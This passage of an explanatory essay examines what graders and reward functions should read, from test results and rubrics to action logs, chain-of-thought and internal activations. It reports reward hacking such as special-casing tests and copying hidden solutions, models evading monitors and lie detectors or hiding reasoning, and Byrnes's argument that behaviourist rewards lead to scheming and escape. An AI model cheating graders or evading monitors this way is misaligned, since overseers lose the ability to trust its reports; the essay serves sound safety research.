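| Plain fix | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Renamed fix | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Special case | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
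| Clean-up | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Copy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

With all the inputs, the grader rejects the three bad attempts, but it also rejects the renamed fix, which works perfectly well.

### The answer and the reference

A grader that sees only the agent's stated total can catch a missing number or an impossible one, such as −40 minutes. It can't tell whether 225 or 315 is right, because a robot could have run for either length of time. Given a reference answer, a short program can check the total by comparing the two numbers.

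Comparing an answer with a reference can fail for trivial reasons. If the reference is 225 minutes, a program that looks for "225" will mark "3 hours 45 minutes" wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual solution for mathematics, which is to require the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. The reference can also be wrong, in which case the grader rewards answers that contain the same mistake.

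Even a correct reference doesn't show how the agent reached its answer. This matters less if the user only wants the number, but here the user also wants an app that works next week.

### Tests that reject correct code

The hidden tests check other weeks in which the robot ran past midnight, so they catch the special case. They also fail the renamed fix, because one test calls the developers' helper function by a name that isn't in the instructions.

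OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found many faults of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the tests, and its solution counts only if every test passes. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests, the description or both.

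In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and required specific implementation details. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

A strong model often failed these problems, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 faulty problems alone are 16% of the 500, even though three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove such faults. OpenAI also found that some models' earlier training had included solutions, which helped them pass tests that were hard to pass from the description alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter,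 memorized from the software's release notes, that the tests happened to require.

SWE-bench Verified is an evaluation, so it measures a model without changing it. The same tests could supply a reward, and their faults would then affect what the model learns. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a training method that makes this easy to calculate. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and the method gives each response an advantage:

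A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here r is the response's own reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a typing error makes the app's test expect 252 instead of 225. Of 16 attempts, 15 fix the bug properly, fail the test and get a reward of 0. The other adds a line that returns 252 for last week and gets 1. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the special case has an advantage of 3.87 and each proper fix has an advantage of −0.26. Training on these rewards makes the model more likely to add special cases, whereas in an evaluation the 6% pass rate might lead someone to investigate the test. If all 16 attempts had been proper fixes, their rewards would have been equal, so the model would have learned nothing from the test.

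### The final state of files or a database

The clean-up passes all the tests because they only call the function, which is now correct. A grader that compares the database before and after the attempt will detect that the old runs are gone. For many computer tasks, the final state is also the best evidence that the agent did the work. If a user asks an agent to schedule a cleaning for Friday, a grader that reads only the reply may accept a false claim that the cleaning is scheduled.

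A comparison of states can also be too strict. The plain fix may leave a temporary file or change a timestamp, and a grader that requires an exact match with a reference database will reject it. The developer has to decide which differences matter. If the check covers only the table of runs, the agent can delete the household's settings without losing reward. The final state also doesn't show changes the agent made and then reversed, or effects outside the recorded files, such as an email it sent.

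### Rubrics

A rubric can cover things that no test measures, such as whether the agent explained the cause of the bug. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into rewards for medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, and another language model used them to grade responses. One version of their reward is

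r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common pitfall counted for 0.9.

With these weights, a rubric for the app might score the special case as follows. In the third column, the grader reads only the reply, in which the agent claims that the bug is fixed. In the last column, the grader also reads the code.

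| Criterion | Weight | Judged from the reply | Judged from the reply and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts each run once in every week | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| States the correct total | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Explains the cause of the bug | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Avoids unrelated changes | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The rubric is identical in both columns. It lists what the grader should look for, but the grader also needs evidence for each criterion. Otherwise, an agent can earn points by claiming to have met it. Even when the grader sees the code, the special case gets 0.66, although the function is still broken. The developer could prevent this by giving no reward unless the first criterion is met.

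Gunjal and colleagues also varied the information given to the grader. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and scored it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The grader gave each response a single mark from 1 to 10, and the table lists what it read for each case.

| Information the grader received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response | 23.9% |
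| Prompt, response and reference answer | 31.7% |
| Prompt, response and rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Prompt, response and rubric written with a reference | 35.9% |
| Prompt, response and rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer accounts for much of the improvement. A rubric written without a reference answer was only 0.3 points better than showing the grader the reference directly, a difference too small to mean much. In a separate comparison, a single list of general criteria for all prompts did worse than criteria written for each prompt, because it missed what particular questions required.

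GPT-4o-mini graded responses both in training and in the main evaluations, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce what that grader scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, which is less open to this objection, the best rubric method scored up to 7% higher than training with a grader given neither a rubric nor a reference.

Rubrics can be used alongside exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that used exact checks for closed-form problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and did better than with either alone. For the app, hidden tests could check the calculation and a rubric could cover the explanation.

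### The log of actions

The copy leaves the same code and database that an honest fix could have left. A grader can tell the two apart only if its input shows that the agent opened the forbidden folder.

METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this information can matter. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In some cases it obtained information about hidden tests or extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

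| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of the model's abilities. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row.

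If a developer used the same tasks for training and rewarded only the final score, successful cheating would earn the same reward as honest success. The advantage formula would then make cheating more common whenever honest attempts often failed. A grader that reads the log can withhold the reward for cheating, but it also needs the task's instructions. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that some cybersecurity exercises explicitly permit methods that would be unacceptable elsewhere. Without the instructions, a grader can't determine whether the folder in our example was forbidden or provided as help.

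A grader that reads the log can make new mistakes. An agent might list the contents of the forbidden folder by accident and then write its own fix. It might open the test file to understand the task or to find out which number to return, and the log entry is the same in both cases. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that in agent tasks it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. A log may also contain the agent's own comments, and a language model acting as grader could take a reassuring comment as evidence.

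It is safer to use the log to enforce a few definite rules, such as a ban on opening certain folders, than to score every action for style. A program can check such rules without a language model. A grader that scores every step may penalise an unfamiliar but legitimate method, as MONA's overseer might.

### Hacking in Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives figures from the company's own training. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had often written special cases into its code to pass tests. Anthropic selected difficult coding problems in its training data where that model had tended to do this, and confirmed that each had a reasonable solution. It then estimated the rate of hacking in two ways. A classifier, a program that sorts outputs into categories, looked for signs of hacking, and hidden tests checked whether the code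 worked on new cases.

Anthropic also made a set of impossible tasks by adding a faulty test or removing something the task needed. It ran these with an ordinary request, both with and without an additional instruction to write a general solution and report any problem with the task or tests. The classifier judged both versions.

| Model | Solvable problems, classifier | Solvable problems, hidden tests | Impossible tasks, ordinary request | Impossible tasks, extra instruction |
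|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 23% | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% | 51% | 19% |

Between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the hacking rate fell by a factor of 11 according to the classifier, but only by about half according to the hidden tests. Hidden tests may count some honest mistakes as hacks, which would keep the measured rate from falling to zero. Or the classifier may have tended to miss the kind of hacks that remained in the newer models. Anthropic developed its classifiers during training to find hacking and used their findings to improve that training, so the classifiers may have become a less independent measure of the result.

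Besides monitoring, Anthropic made the training environments harder to exploit, made their instructions more consistent with what earned reward, and made the reward itself more robust. Because the company made these changes together, the figures don't show how much any one of them helped. The rate of hacking also clearly depended on the environment. In one training environment, the classifier found hacking in 54% of Sonnet 3.7's attempts and 15% of Opus 4's. In another, it found hacking in 4% and 2%, respectively.

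On the impossible tasks, an agent that correctly reports a faulty test has done what a user would want, but many reward functions give it no credit because the grader reads only the test results. The developer could let the agent submit such a report and reward the report if the fault is real. The grader would then need to inspect the test, because otherwise the agent could avoid any difficult task by calling it impossible.

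### Grading the steps in mathematics

The choice between results and actions takes a simpler form in mathematics. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each step of the working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on primary-school word problems. For process supervision, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and a reward model learned from these marks.

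Their results table includes the following methods. The last column gives the share of correctly answered solutions that contained at least one wrong step.

| Starting point | What supplied the reward | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| A few worked examples | Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
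| Imitating human solutions | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on marked steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only the final answer gave reasonable answers but often poor working, unless the model had first learned from human solutions. Uesato and colleagues count learning from those solutions as process supervision too, since it uses every step. After that training, marking the model's steps brought no further improvement. The figures in the last column are also rough. The 12.4%, for example, would be 2.1% if both human markers had to find an error and 22.8% if only one did.

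A reward model trained only on final-answer labels also agreed more closely with people's marks for the steps than with those labels. Checking the steps was apparently a good way to predict whether the answer was correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may be specific to simple word problems.

About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, studied harder mathematics problems using far more data, with 800,000 marked steps from 75,000 solutions. When their process-trained reward model chose among many solutions to each test problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On a separate set of recent mathematics and science exam questions, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for picking the most common answer.

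The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They labelled one set of solutions in three ways, using the large process-trained model in place of human markers. Labels for each step worked best, followed by one label from the large model for the whole solution, and then a check of the final answer. Unlike a final-answer check, the large model could mark a solution wrong if faulty working had led to a correct answer.

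Combining the scores for each step can introduce another error. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. If every step has a probability of 0.9, a solution with 5 steps scores 0.59 and one with 20 steps scores 0.12, so longer solutions score lower when the grader is slightly unsure of every step. A model in training could exploit this by merging several steps into one. Lightman and colleagues couldn't have observed this behaviour, because they only used the reward models to choose between finished solutions and did not train a model on the scores.

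### From learned step graders to fixed checks

DeepSeek went back to grading outcomes for its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. Its accuracy on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The paper says DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tried step graders early in the project but dropped them, partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is right.

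The final model, DeepSeek-R1, did use learned rewards for general questions. The reward model for helpfulness read only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The one for harmlessness read the whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful content could appear anywhere. DeepSeek found that the helpfulness reward could keep rising while performance on programming problems fell, so it used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

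*VeriGate* (2026) says step graders help training identify which steps deserve credit, but warns against naively using them as the main reward, since a model can exploit their mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned grader with programs. Each building block of a solution declares what type of data it accepts and returns, and a program checks that every step matches those types. In the app, such a check could catch a function that returns text instead of a number, but it wouldn't catch the midnight bug, because 315 and 225 are both numbers.

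*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the grader. A model reads a solution, thinks about it and predicts whether the outcome is correct, and its reward depends only on that prediction. The idea is that the model will learn to check the steps because doing so improves its predictions, much as the earlier word-problem study observed. This works only if the steps determine the outcome. If the agent can copy the right total, a correct outcome is no evidence that the steps were sound.

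### Larger action spaces

A model that answers a mathematics question can do little except write text, so it can cheat only by exploiting the answer checker. A coding agent can also edit tests, read files and change the software that scores it. Each additional tool gives an agent more ways to obtain the reward without doing the task. Nobody can list all these ways in advance, and models get better at finding them as they improve. This suggests that reward hacking will become more common as developers give agents longer tasks and more tools, unless graders improve too.

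Consistent with this argument, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that earlier systems mostly found hacks by accident, while recent models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and plan several steps to get a high score. It cites a test of o3 in which between 1% and 2% of attempts included some form of reward hacking. It attributes the trend to more reinforcement learning and to greater ability, since older models couldn't have carried out many of these hacks even if they had tried.

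One reply is that graders can use the same improvements. Recognising a cheat is often easier than inventing one, so a capable language model with access to the log might identify a hack that nobody had described to it. Many hacks succeed because the grader never receives the relevant information, and checking for deleted records doesn't require much intelligence. The lower rates for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 are some evidence that developers can make progress while models become more capable. But GPT-5.6 Sol's record a year later shows that this progress isn't guaranteed, and a falling rate is hard to interpret when it is based on the grader's own detections.

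The policy also has the advantage of more data. It can make millions of attempts and receive a score for each, whereas the grader usually needs a person to settle ambiguous cases. If a coding agent finds a shortcut that is neither clearly forbidden nor clearly acceptable, even a more capable grader would have to guess what the user would have wanted.

Developers can make the grader's job easier by limiting what the agent can do. For the app, they could leave the solution folder out of the agent's environment, run the hidden tests on another machine and give the agent a copy of the database that it can't permanently damage. The grader would then no longer need the log to catch the agent copying the solution. This protection depends on the agent staying inside its environment. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models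 and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

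## Whether the reward should read a model's reasoning and internal states

A log can show that a coding agent opened a test file, and its chain of thought may show why. Suppose the agent with the midnight bug writes that the test covers only last week, so it can just return 225. A grader that reads this can refuse the reward without running hidden tests. The chain of thought is relevant and takes almost no effort to collect, but Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep it out of the reward. This is the clearest current case of developers withholding useful information from a reward function.

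### Keeping an independent check

Developers want to read the reasoning themselves or have a monitor read it. A monitor is a program, often another language model, that flags attempts in which the agent seems to be cheating.

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts and says so in its reasoning in 80 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning flags those 80. The developer then deducts reward for every flag, and after more training the monitor flags only 8 in 1,000. The agent may now cheat in 10 attempts and admit it in 8, or it may still cheat in 100 and admit it in 8. The developer can't tell from the flags whether training has removed the cheating or only the admissions. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that penalising a model's stated reasoning can teach the model to conceal it.

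If the developer instead leaves the monitor out of the reward and fixes the tests that rewarded cheating, a fall from 80 flags to 8 is much better evidence that the agent is cheating less, because training did not directly reward it for changing what it writes.

Anthropic compares this to dividing data for a predictive model, where researchers fit the model on one part, tune it on a second and keep a third for the final test. Anthropic treats its monitoring and alignment audits as the final test. If these reveal a problem, the company builds a simple, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and uses that evaluation to compare possible remedies. The training data for the remedy come from another separate source.

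The separation is a matter of degree, since Anthropic does change its training after a monitor finds something. During early internal use, for example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or destroyed files while cleaning up. Anthropic added training environments that elicit and penalise such behaviour. They give no reward for finishing the task, because rewarding success while penalising visible misconduct could favour misconduct that is harder to see. Anthropic also built them without repeatedly checking the results against its evaluations.

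One of Anthropic's tests suggests how much less a monitor can detect when something optimises against it. The company took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. With one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still triggered a severe warning. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's comments, about 40% of the hacks no longer triggered one. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against this monitor. That reason would not apply to a company that put the monitor's score in the reward. However, the test involved rewriting old records, so the 40% is not an estimate of the effect of reinforcement learning.

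### How reasoning reached the reward by accident

Anthropic has a policy of not training against the chain of thought, but a technical error let the reward code read Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (single training attempts). In some cases the code passed the reasoning on to a learned reward model. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

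Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed earlier cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A different technical error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the training signal in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also reached the training signal, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

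Redwood Research doesn't know how the largest error arose, but guesses that many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that all of them hid the reasoning. It argues that a simple audit would probably have found the problem. If 8% of the reward function's actual inputs contained reasoning, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood Research also suggests changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and computing the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the function must be using the reasoning.

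It estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of weeks. These estimates come from outsiders who haven't seen Anthropic's systems. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic had already found one such error in Opus 4.6 and then trained Mythos Preview with another.

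Redwood Research praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors and notes that the company's safety case for Mythos Preview doesn't depend much on readable reasoning. Redwood therefore doesn't take the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Its article also congratulates OpenAI on apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training.

OpenAI then disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect this kind of error, run it on past training, and found that graders had read the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for the reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research read a draft of OpenAI's post before publication, and OpenAI added information in response to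 its questions.

### Looking for damage afterwards

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but its tests provide some reassurance. In one, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not suffer. If the model had been hiding information in its choice of words, the paraphrase should have removed that information and made performance worse.

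Other tests measured whether the model could keep a secret. In SHADE-Arena, a model had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. In another test, a model had to protect a password during a long conversation with an agent trying to extract it. No recent model did this reliably, and Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview.

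The 3.8% can't be attributed to the training error, because Mythos Preview is more capable than its predecessors in general, and Opus 4.6, an obvious model to compare it with, was trained with the same error. Isolating the error's effect would require a second copy of Mythos Preview trained without it. Anthropic also points out that the prompts in these tests contain the secret, which may make it harder to keep than a goal the model acquired in training.

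OpenAI looked for damage more directly. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found that the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave. Its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found the monitorability score unaffected. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning, and various properties of the reasoning did not change. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

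Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader lowered the reward only for those. The penalty would then affect 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Comparing average scores would not detect this, and the monitorability score could stay the same because the rest of the reasoning had not changed. But training might still have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal. Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one may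 involve more training than most published experiments on the subject. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

In that case, the reasoning would probably still show when the model was about to do something harmful, but developers would lose early evidence that it had a bad goal at all. Later models' reasoning could lack the same evidence, because developers train them partly on the outputs of earlier models. Anthropic describes a similar inheritance in its own models. Each learns early in training from transcripts of its predecessors, and the chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

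The review's verdict also depends on trusting OpenAI. The reviewer says the published material is not convincing if readers assume the company chose its evidence to reassure them.

### Hidden from the reward and still hard to read

A model's reasoning can become less informative even if the reward never reads it. The model uses the same network to write its reasoning and its answers, so training on the answers can change the reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's, and that this spillover explains more of the difference than accidental grading of the reasoning does. In their review of OpenAI, his colleagues likewise warn against focusing so much on accidental grading that companies neglect other causes.

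OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly the situation can change. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the company's tests of whether models can control their own reasoning when instructed to. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the models followed such instructions at these rates:

| Model | Followed instructions to modify its reasoning |
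|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra sometimes wrote much less of its reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading it. Some successful simulated attacks contained only commands and no written reasoning. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. This drop is less reassuring because Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI says the results don't mean that Astra routinely deceives people, and it is looking into monitors that read the model's internal activity.

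OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other claims, they will assess whether training avoided giving models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Their check on the first claim might well catch a grader that reads the wrong field, provided they can see what the graders received.

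### The older case for grading the reasoning

Some researchers have favored letting the reward read a model's reasoning. Lightman and colleagues compared step rewards with answer rewards in mathematics and argued that step rewards were safer, because they train a model to reason in a way that people have approved and should find easier to follow.

This argument works best when a grader can check a step without trusting the model. Anyone can check a solution's claim that 60 + 45 + 30 + 90 = 225. But when a coding agent writes that it intends to fix the bug for every week, the grader can't tell from the sentence whether this is true, so rewarding it rewards the agent for sounding conscientious. Even in mathematics, grading the steps makes them somewhat less useful as an independent check. That loss may be acceptable when the model can do little except produce a proof and the proof has to be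 correct anyway. It matters more for an agent with access to files and the internet.

### Byrnes on rewards that see only behaviour

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks hiding a model's thoughts from the reward creates a more serious problem. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on outwardly visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in this field are behaviourist, including those that count points in a game and those that learn from human ratings of a chatbot's answers. He says an AI is scheming if it pretends to cooperate while secretly looking for opportunities to escape control or do something extremely harmful, even if no opportunity ever comes.

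Byrnes is mainly concerned with what he calls brain-like AGI, a system not yet built that would invent technologies and carry out long projects using learning methods similar to the brain's. He expects the argument to apply to language models too if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning.

Byrnes notes that a behaviourist reward can punish a lie only if something detects it. No detector catches everything, so the agent will sometimes earn more reward by breaking a rule. Training therefore supports "follow the rules" only some of the time, but it always supports "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". Byrnes expects the agent to learn the second rule and to generalise it from small evasions to large ones, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet. The copy could gather money and power there, which would help with almost any goal the agent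 might have.

An example with invented numbers shows when the second rule earns more reward. Suppose honest work on a coding task earns an average reward of 0.6, undetected cheating earns 1 and detected cheating earns −1. Suppose also that the developer can detect all cheating on 95% of tasks and none on the other 5%.

| Rule the agent follows | Average on checked tasks | Average on unchecked tasks | Overall average |
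|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheat | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Always cheat | −1 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Cheat only on unchecked tasks | 0.6 | 1 | 0.62 |

An agent that cheats only on tasks it thinks are unchecked gets 0.02 more reward on average than an honest one, provided it identifies those tasks correctly. If it mistakes 2% of the checked tasks for unchecked ones, its average falls to 0.59, which is less than the honest agent gets. Better checking can therefore favour honesty without being perfect, as long as the agent can't reliably tell which tasks are unchecked.

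A commenter under Byrnes's post makes much the same objection, arguing that AI assistants that help with oversight only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. The commenter also thinks that rewards over short periods give little reason to seek power, and that Byrnes should conclude that scheming might happen, not that it will. Byrnes revised the post in response. He grants that capable assistants might stop an agent from drifting far towards serious misconduct, but maintains that they would not stop it from wanting to misbehave if it were sure of success. He compares the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and would love to go into space, since it is easy to stop the child from going but hard to stop the child from wanting to.

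Developers could also set traps, giving the agent apparently safe chances to break the rules and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes replies that this would teach the agent which chances are traps. Guards can punish a prisoner for several escape attempts, and he will still walk out if they disappear and the gate is open. But the analogy assumes that the agent already wants to escape, and the dispute is about whether training would produce that desire.

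Current models provide some evidence, but not enough to settle the question. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research on covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about it before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Training can evidently make this behaviour much rarer in tests, but a few serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they had become more aware of being tested. This is also what we would expect if Byrnes's argument is right. The researchers relied on being able to read the models' reasoning, which they could have trusted less if a reward had graded it.

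Byrnes does not expect current chatbots trained on human ratings to scheme as he describes. He thinks most of their ability comes from learning to predict text, and developers keep the later reinforcement learning weak. He is less sure about models that developers train heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and notes that some of these already lie and cheat.

### What a reward could take from inside the agent

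Byrnes proposes rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking, rather than only on what it does. The information about its thinking would come from interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. A chain of thought is a poor substitute because it is text the model produces, much like its answer, so a reward based on it still depends on something the model does.

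Byrnes's main evidence that such rewards can work is the human brain, which he thinks calculates some of its rewards from a person's own thoughts. His *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of someone who sees a large spider, which causes an inborn detector to produce an unpleasant signal. If the signal depended only on sight, people would learn to end it by closing their eyes, which is the same fault as in the robot vacuum that turns to face a wall. People stay frightened with their eyes shut because, in Byrnes's account, the brain learns to predict the signal from related thoughts, so believing that a spider is nearby also triggers it. Rewards based on an agent's beliefs are meant to have a similar effect. Byrnes thinks people also feel rewarded when they imagine that their friends would approve of them, which could help explain why many behave decently when nobody is watching.

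Even if this account of the brain is right, it doesn't specify which internal signals an engineer should use. Byrnes admits that he hasn't explained in detail how his pessimistic argument would fail for rewards of this kind. He also says that some of these rewards make matters worse, such as a curiosity reward, which depends on how surprising the agent finds something. Another commenter argues, and Byrnes partly agrees, that an imperfect reading of the agent's thoughts has the same weakness as an imperfect reading of its behaviour, since the agent could learn to produce the internal signs of sincerity.

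Internal signals contain information that the written reasoning lacks. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. This makes the signals attractive as reward inputs, but also valuable as a check on a model whose written reasoning is incomplete. Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read internal activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a network.

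### Lie detectors in the training loop

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether using a lie detector in training makes a model honest or teaches it to get past the detector. The detector is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether its answer is deceptive. They built 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful response with a deceptive one, and used the detector when labeling which responses were better.

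Training with the lie detector produced honest models under some conditions and evasive ones under others. With GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1, some models evaded the detector and gave deceptive responses more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies or if a strong enough KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of compared responses, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

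A simple calculation helps to explain the importance of the detection rate. Suppose a lie earns one point more than the truth if it goes undetected and one point less if the detector catches it. If the detector catches a share d of lies, lying brings an average advantage of

(1 − d) × 1 − d × 1 = 1 − 2d

Lying has a positive average advantage when the detection rate d is below 50%. A detector that catches 80% of lies gives lying an average advantage of −0.6, but that 80% is an average over many kinds of lie. If the detector catches only 20% of one kind, that kind has an advantage of +0.6, and a model that tries many different responses in training may find it. A model trained with DPO has less chance of finding it because DPO doesn't generate new responses during training. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the responses on which the detector was accurate.

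Cundy and Gleave could tell honest models from evasive ones because they had built the examples and knew which responses were deceptive. A developer who puts a lie detector in the reward because nobody can check the answers doesn't have that knowledge, and can't get it from the detector once training has optimised against it. The developer could keep a second detector for testing, but if both learned from the same examples, they would probably miss many of the same lies.

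## Testing a choice of reward inputs before and during training

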